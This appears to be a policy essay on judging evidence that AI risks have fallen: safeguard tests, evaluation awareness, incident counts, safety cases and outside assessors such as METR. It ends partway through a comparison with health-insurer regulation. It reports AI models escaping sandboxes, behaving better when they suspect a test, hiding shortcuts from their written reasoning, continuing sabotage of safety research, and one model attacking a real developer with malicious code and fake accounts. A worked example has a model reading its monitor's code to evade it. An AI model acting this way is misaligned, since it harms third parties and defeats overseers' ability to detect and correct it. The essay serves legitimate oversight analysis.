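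Replication is a better test than a count of papers, because splitting one study into three papers raises the count without making the result more reliable. An independent team would repeat the experiment, ideally on different models and data. In Anthropic's first experiment, the step from small models to Claude Sonnet 4 was more informative than the 0.97 result. AI agents have also made some replication very cheap. Each method in the follow-up took about 30 minutes to train on one chip, so an outsider could rerun training for 50 randomly chosen methods in 25 GPU-hours, plus testing time. Most outsiders couldn't replicate research that requires a frontier model, because only a few companies have one.

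Adoption shows whether anyone thought the work was worth using. If Larch publishes a safeguard but leaves it out of its own products, outsiders should want to know why. Adoption by rivals is stronger evidence, since they have no reason to flatter Larch and must bear the cost of using its method. However, companies also adopt methods that make their products more appealing. Strauss and colleagues observe that alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent, and Ren and colleagues found some benchmarks hard to distinguish from capability tests, including benchmarks of what people prefer. The most convincing evidence would therefore be several companies' continued use of a safeguard that costs them money and doesn't make their models more capable.

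## Measured reductions in risk: tests and incidents

If several rivals pay to use the same safeguard, they presumably think it works. Checking whether they are right requires comparing how often the system fails with and without it. Developers and government testers now publish many such results, which are the most direct evidence outsiders have that a risk has fallen. But the results are easy to misread, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and companies that search harder for incidents find more of them.

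### Failures with and without a safeguard

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, has a filter meant to stop its model from helping people make nerve agents. Its testers first decide who the attacker is (say, a chemistry graduate with a week to spare) and what counts as a failure (an answer that an expert thinks would help). They then write 400 requests that such a person might make and split them at random between two versions of the system, one with the filter and one without. Experts grade the answers without knowing which version gave them.

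The unfiltered version gives useful answers to 40 of 200 requests, or 20 percent. The filtered version gives them to 4 of 200, or 2 percent, so the failure rate is 18 percentage points lower. The standard error of this difference is √(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200), or about 3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 12 to 24 points. Larch could also say that the filter prevents 90 percent of failures, but the interval around that figure is wide. The table shows what happens if Larch runs a test ten times as large and gets the same rates.

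| Requests per version | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Share of failures prevented (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 4 | 12 to 24 | 73% to 96% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 40 | 16 to 20 | 86% to 93% |

These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that the requests are independent. If Larch's testers had ten ideas and reworded each of them forty times, the rewordings of each idea would tend to succeed or fail together, and the real uncertainty would be much larger. No interval accounts for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

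Larch should also send harmless chemistry questions through the filter, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The number of blocked requests isn't much use without knowing how many were harmless. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that the company says its safeguards are just as robust. Both can be true if the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. To check, someone would have to test both models on harmful requests.

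Another method is to measure how long experts take to defeat the safeguards using any attack they like. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its experts needed minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but hours for a model released six months later. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. This method is more realistic than a fixed list of requests because real attackers also adapt when blocked. However, the result depends on who the experts are, and once somebody shares a working attack, the next attacker may need only minutes.

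### From 39 percent to 3

One of the largest recent improvements is in sandbox escapes. Pogorelec reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, which gives a model a routine task and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. A company could therefore report 3 percent or 30 percent for much the same behaviour, depending on whether it counted leaving the sandbox or misusing what was there.

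Chance can't explain the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent unless the test was tiny. Even with only 100 scenarios per model, the confidence intervals would be about 30 to 49 percent and 1 to 9 percent, which don't overlap. But Anthropic would need around 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1 percent from 3.3 percent.

It is harder to say what caused the drop, because Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in their training, their abilities and how often they suspect a test. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also isolated such effects by adding safeguards to the same model and comparing the results. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96 percent, which at best would turn a rate of one in three into about one in 75.

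These percentages don't measure the chance of an escape in ordinary work, because Siren tempts the model on purpose. To estimate that chance, Anthropic would also need to know how often a real sandbox has a hole with something useful on the other side.

Test results can also change what a company does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up sales in a very competitive market, so its decision is good evidence that it took the tests seriously. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in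 November. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to judge how much safer the successor is.

A decision like this is more convincing if the company has set the pass mark in advance, because a pass doesn't mean much if nobody can say what result would have been a fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on dangerous capabilities and then decides by "vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants to know what result in the biology tests would have crossed the company's threshold.

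### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In tests for UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model may behave well only when it suspects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

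Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 scenarios of a test. If every scenario is evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 96 of the scenarios, and would have behaved worse without that suspicion, only the other four are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises to 53 percent.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a model suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, and that what they learned about tests in training may make them behave more safely even when they don't mention one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same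 whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

A model may also behave worse because it thinks a simulation has no consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. Something like this happened in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access switched on. The model, which had described its targets as simulated, submitted malicious code to a real software developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it.

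Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the attack. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its work so far to include evidence that the developer was real, then let it continue in a simulation with no internet access. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12 percent, with an interval from about 4 to 30 percent).

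Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after the same kind of edits, even though they said when asked that attacking would harm real people. A developer that only asked its model questions would have got a much more reassuring result than one that watched what the model did.

Opus 5.5 did not attack in these experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved on earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or test awareness. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

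Even the amount of test awareness is hard to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 as 43 percent, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. That figure covers only transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) in which the model's internal states linked its suspicion of being tested to a real choice, whereas UK AISI's 96 percent covers any case in which the model considered that it might be in a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models that think someone is testing their skills, such as keeping to a word count, from those that think someone is testing whether they follow safety guidelines. The total share of runs with test awareness can rise without any change in the share in which the model suspects a safety test.

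Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how common awareness is without estimating how it changes behaviour. Researchers with access to a model's internals can estimate this effect directly. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which a team trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If Larch adjusted its own model this way and the failure rate stayed at 2 percent, its original result would be much more credible, whereas a rise to 15 percent would mean that the result was largely an effect of the test.

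### Training towards the test

A model can also learn to look better without recognising that it is being tested. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally included the model's written reasoning when penalising shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer that monitored only the written reasoning would have reported a large improvement in honesty, when the model had mostly learned not to mention its shortcuts. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

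The accident is a clear example of Goodhart's law. It also affects other tests, because testers often rely on the same reasoning to work out why a model did something. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A more common problem is a filter that its developer has trained on the test requests. To measure the effect, Larch could use 200 of its nerve-agent requests to improve the filter and keep the other 200 from its engineers. If the filter fails on 0.5 percent of the first set and 6 percent of the second, Larch should publish the second figure. Tests of a model's character carry the same risk. Anthropic runs Siren on new models to decide what to fix, so Siren will need fresh scenarios to provide evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment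 Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on the risk of "contamination or 'Goodharting'" in training.

As with benchmarks, developers can choose a behavioural test that suits them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that UK AISI has been using to study whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In one round of tests, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any model. It also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. A company that wanted to advertise Mythos Preview could truthfully quote only the first result.

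### Counting incidents

Incidents avoid some of these problems because they involve real systems and real people. But the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look for them.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems.

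In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found some transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

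Anthropic's public count of break-ins rose from zero to four in under two months, although all four had happened before the first disclosure. The count rose because the company had searched more thoroughly, not because its models had become more dangerous in August.

All four incidents also happened in tests from the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Fixing that mistake could reduce new break-ins to zero without making any model more careful. This would be a real improvement in safety, but it would be wrong to credit it to alignment training.

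An incident rate also needs a suitable denominator. Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses 43 test runs as the denominator, and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of them (21 percent, with an interval from about 11 to 35 percent). These were hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

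The definition of an incident can matter just as much. The nine runs affected real people and organisations, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that they caused no real-world harm. UK AISI treated them as part of a single security incident. A regulator could record nine incidents if it counted runs, one if it counted reports, or none if it counted injuries.

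Better detection can even make reported incidents rise while actual incidents fall. Suppose Larch's models escape from their sandboxes 20 times in one quarter and its monitors catch a fifth of the escapes, so it reports four. Larch then improves both its sandboxes and its monitors. In the next quarter, the models escape 10 times and the monitors catch four-fifths of the escapes, so Larch reports eight.

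To correct for this, a company needs to know how much its monitors miss. UK AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating on tests and ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. UK AISI still treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitor Anthropic used would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

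If a regulator rewarded low incident counts, companies could easily lower them without lying. Larch could search fewer transcripts, define an incident as something that causes financial loss, or let staff know that managers dislike incident reports. Anthropic's decision to expand its search from 141,000 to 481 million transcripts could only raise its count, and a ranking by incident count would have placed it below a company that had never searched. Rewarding low counts would therefore leave people knowing less about the milder failures that might warn them of a serious one.

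Incident reports can also correct a judgement based on tests. In its system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk "very low". In the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. The change is modest, but a company that punished staff for reporting incidents might not have made it.

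### Private tests, outside testers and reporting duties

An outside body can make a test harder to game by keeping the questions private and giving the developer only the results. It also has to limit how often the developer can submit a model. Otherwise, the developer could learn about the test by submitting one version after another and watching the score, much as some of Anthropic's research agents did with single answers.

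Private questions don't stop a model from recognising the general style of a test, so testers also need good access to the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they know they are being tested. For its investigation, UK AISI could read the models' full written reasoning. A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could also study uncensored transcripts, and UK AISI is sharing those transcripts with METR for an independent review.

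METR had much less information in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a developer can block a bad review, readers can't tell how many bad reviews there have been.

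Outside testers make mistakes as well. The attack on the real developer happened in a test run by UK AISI, which had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. These precautions are sensible, but a test without open internet access is less like a real attack, and models may find it easier to recognise as a test.

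A law could require companies to report incidents instead of leaving disclosure voluntary. It would count near misses as incidents, set a deadline for reporting, and penalise companies for hiding incidents rather than for having them. Companies would also report what share of their transcripts they had searched and what share of the incidents deliberately planted in those transcripts the search had found. Suppose Larch searched a random 90 percent of its transcripts, found 80 percent of the incidents planted in them, and reported eight escapes. Readers could estimate the total number of escapes by dividing 8 by 0.9 × 0.8, which gives about 11.

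## Safety cases and outside risk assessments

Larch's models escaped about 11 times. To decide whether the company should keep using them, someone has to weigh the escapes together with the test results and the precautions. The most formal way to do this is a safety case, which offshore oil operators and military aircraft makers have written for decades. AI developers have mostly published less formal risk reports, in which they assess the risks of their own models. Some have also begun letting outside assessors examine the evidence.

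### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, which should be precise enough that it could turn out to be false. The author divides this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The author then states the assumptions behind the evidence and lists any unresolved doubts.

Suppose Larch wants its engineers to use a new model as a coding agent for three months before releasing it. One danger is that the model will copy its own weights (the files that contain a trained model) to a computer outside the company, where nobody could switch it off. The table shows a short safety case with invented numbers.

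| Part | What Larch writes |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The chance that the model copies its weights out of the company within three months is at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Sub-claim 1 | The model will have about 1,000 opportunities and will try at most 10 times |
| Sub-claim 2 | The monitor catches at least 99 percent of attempts |
| Sub-claim 3 | Limits on outgoing data stop at least 99 percent of the attempts that the monitor misses |
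| Evidence | 300 tests of each sub-claim without a single failure |
| Assumptions | The model behaves in tests as it does at work; it doesn't know what the monitor looks for; it stays the same for three months |
| Unresolved doubt | There may be a way out that the testers overlooked |

After 300 tests without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 percent on each failure rate. The expected number of successful attempts is then at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.001, which supports the top claim.

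A reviewer then notices that Larch keeps the monitor's code alongside the code its agents work on. The model could read the monitor's code and make only the attempts that the monitor will miss. The monitor would then catch nothing, and the expected number of successes would rise to 10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The risk would be about 1 in 10, a hundred times what Larch claimed, even though its tests were genuine and its arithmetic was correct.

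Larch can't support its claim just by being fairly sure that the model won't do this. If Larch is 90 percent sure, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 in 90. If it is 99 percent sure, the risk is still about 1 in 500, twice the figure in the top claim. Nearly all of the risk in the first calculation comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce that chance. Larch would have to move the monitor's code to where the model can't access it, or repeat the tests with a model that has read the code.

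### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the developer's controls are strong enough to stop a model that could cause one. The third is that the model is trustworthy enough not to try, even if the controls couldn't stop it. The fourth is that when people can no longer judge these things themselves, they can rely on the advice of other AI systems that they have good reason to trust. Larch's first sub-claim is about trustworthiness, and the other two are about control.

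The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model can't cause the harm, but it stops working once models become capable enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written partly by researchers at UK AISI, provides a template for this argument and applies it to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails at them. But the list may be incomplete, and the tasks may be harder or easier than a real attack.

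Larch's case is a much simplified version of the one in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), which is about an agent that might steal data from the company using it. The paper's main evidence comes from a red team, a group that plays the attacker and makes a model try to steal data. This partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the test doesn't depend on the model choosing to misbehave. The developer still has to show that the red team got the model's best effort and that the safeguards will work as well in real use as they did in the test.

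In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a cyber inability case. They found this difficult but thought the attempt could improve the case. In the Larch example, the 90 percent is likewise only a guess, but writing it down shows which assumption to investigate first.

### What developers publish instead

Anthropic's risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed, help show how far current practice is from this. In a pilot report, Anthropic judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models it had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) agreed with this conclusion after reading the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sending the company written questions and interviewing key employees.

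METR was much more critical of a section of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

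METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had made a poor case for it, and a reader who learned only that METR agreed would have missed that weakness.

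METR published two versions of this review, one of the report it first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. METR (2026) had done the same in March with a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Readers can therefore see what the company changed after criticism, including any mistakes it corrected before publication.

Much of the evidence remained private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions an internal review, results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and a list of the survey questions. METR also drew on the sabotage report it had reviewed in March, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR's March review (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

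Even the wording can differ between the public and private versions of a report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In the public version, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

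The August report covered models as of 15 July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could miss this disagreement if they saw only the "low" rating.

Unlike these reports, a full safety case would support a decision the company was about to make. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that a risk report covers events only up to a month before publication. A safety case would also state in advance how much risk was acceptable, and it would connect each piece of evidence to a particular claim, so that a reviewer who rejected the staff survey could see which conclusions depended on it.

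Cotra (2026), who works at METR, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather assessors investigate those questions themselves than check a company's argument. If she is right, asking developers for full safety cases now could produce documents like Larch's, in which precise numbers make people seem to know more than they do.

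### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors now see far more than they did a year ago. For its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and had access to the models' written reasoning. It gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic sensibly argues that some evidence about safety would help criminals or competitors if published, so somebody outside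 the company should see it and report their conclusions.

The terms for outside assessments have improved since Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, which Anthropic had the right to veto. Under METR's October 2026 approach to transparency, a company may still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose the redaction and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

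The first large test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

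METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

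### Reading around the redactions

Readers can still check part of the argument. In a published analysis of a combined benchmark score, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. From the published evidence alone, readers can therefore conclude that progress has probably accelerated, but not by how much.

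Trusting METR's judgement as well doesn't narrow the range much, since METR would accept anything from about 1.3 to 3. Trust matters more for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. Brinsa points out that outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to compare possible causes, and Anthropic's own employees disagreed about how much was due to AI. The 80 percent therefore deserves less weight than the factor of two.

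The assessment also reports informal polls in which Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. As Brinsa observes, people can work much faster without the company's models improving at anything like the same rate. When assessors openly discount a striking number, readers have some reason to trust how they handle numbers they can't publish.

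It is much harder to infer anything from the redactions themselves. Anthropic told METR that they were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, because Bot Mutiny lists measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material, which a competitor would find useful. But the same kind of evidence could also embarrass Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which concern motivated the redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

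Legislators could not get the unredacted report either. After a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If commercial secrecy were the only obstacle, a committee could perhaps read the evidence in private, as some legislatures do with military secrets.

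None of METR's November figures measures how much effort Anthropic puts into safety. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capability research, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That doesn't show that the result would have been bad. But an independent check would have been the obvious way to test Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July.

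### How a developer can get the answer it wants

Whoever writes a safety case chooses the claim it defends. Larch's claim covers only the copying of weights, so it would still be true even if the model secretly weakened the safety tests for its successor. A reviewer might check every step, find no mistakes and approve the document without asking whether Larch had chosen the wrong danger. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February report had a milder version of this problem, because it focused on full automation and neglected what could happen before then.

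Authors also tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. Larch's engineers want to use the new model, so they will probably investigate a failed test until they find an innocent explanation, and accept a successful one without checking it. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer could easily have been an honest mistake, but authors are least likely to notice mistakes that favour their conclusion.

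If the company also selects the assessor, the result can be biased even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors would put Larch's risk of a disaster at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 6 percent, an average of 2.5 percent. If Larch knows their views and hires the most optimistic, the public will hear only the 0.5 percent estimate. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments require several assessors with employee-level access and use a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. It still expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game.

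Developers can also influence assessments more subtly by controlling access. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if no developer threatens to exclude it.

Assessors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the company said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who is first author on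 the control safety case described above, said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This could damage future assessments even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing what staff may share, and with whom, before an assessment starts.

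### Whether the assessors are independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time, which a bank can't do with its government supervisor.

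METR partly addresses concerns about its independence. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. In the November assessment, it reported that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Anthropic's criteria bar assessors from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

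METR's published criticism is better evidence of independence than any policy, since an assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have written the May review. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in the 2025 pilot and in both 2026 reviews of automated research. A company can more easily tolerate criticism of its reasoning than a verdict that it should stop using its best model. Nobody knows yet how Anthropic would respond to such a verdict, or whether METR would keep its access afterwards.

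Adversarial review is one way to avoid relying on anyone's goodwill, because the reviewer's job is to defeat the safeguards or the argument for them. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR hasn't verified this. Larch could have its safety case reviewed this way by paying a second team to write the case against using the model and publishing both cases.

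Cotra argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own view and tell competent assessors from merely friendly ones. Publication would also let other companies copy safety practices that work, since competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately. Cotra admits that complete openness isn't possible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

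Publishing evidence would make METR's ties to Anthropic matter less, because readers would have to take less on trust. The November assessment fell well short of this. METR disclosed the shortfall, which helps protect readers from being misled, but couldn't fix it.

### Too little time for a strong case

Some researchers doubt that developers could write a convincing safety case for very capable AI even if they wanted to. A high-assurance case has to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that if very capable AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't have the methods to show this, and he doubts they would wait until they did. In that situation, he thinks it makes more sense to work on measures that need few resources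 and reduce a large risk than to perfect an argument that the risk is tiny.

The pace of research makes this worse. METR published its review of the July models 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in about seven months. Larch's case would go out of date even sooner, because it assumes that the model stays the same for three months. A developer that updates its agents every few weeks would have to keep rewriting the case or argue about models it hasn't trained yet.

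Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI could suddenly produce much more capable systems. The AI Futures Project agrees that even a limit of 1 percent a month might be extremely difficult to establish. It proposes that assessors examine a company's plans for surprises as well as its current models. Before a training run, Larch would have to show what it will do if the new model is more capable than expected, or if it catches a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. The assessor would also need good reason to believe that Larch's managers would follow the plan even if that meant shutting down their best model.

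## What happened when other regulators audited spending and staffing

Outside assessors of AI companies are still negotiating over what information they may see. US regulators have had legal powers over health insurers and nursing homes for years, and have used them to collect detailed figures on spending and staffing. Researchers who studied how the companies responded found that, in both industries, the figures improved or looked good for reasons that had little to do with better service. NATO's members, who have no regulator, have had similar arguments over military budgets.

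### Eighty cents of every dollar

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set a minimum for health insurers' "medical loss ratio", the share of premiums they spend on medical claims and on improving the quality of care. The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. Since 2011, an insurer that falls short in any state has had to refund the difference to its customers. Under the 80 percent minimum, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on care owes $1. Insurers paid over $1 billion in refunds for 2011.

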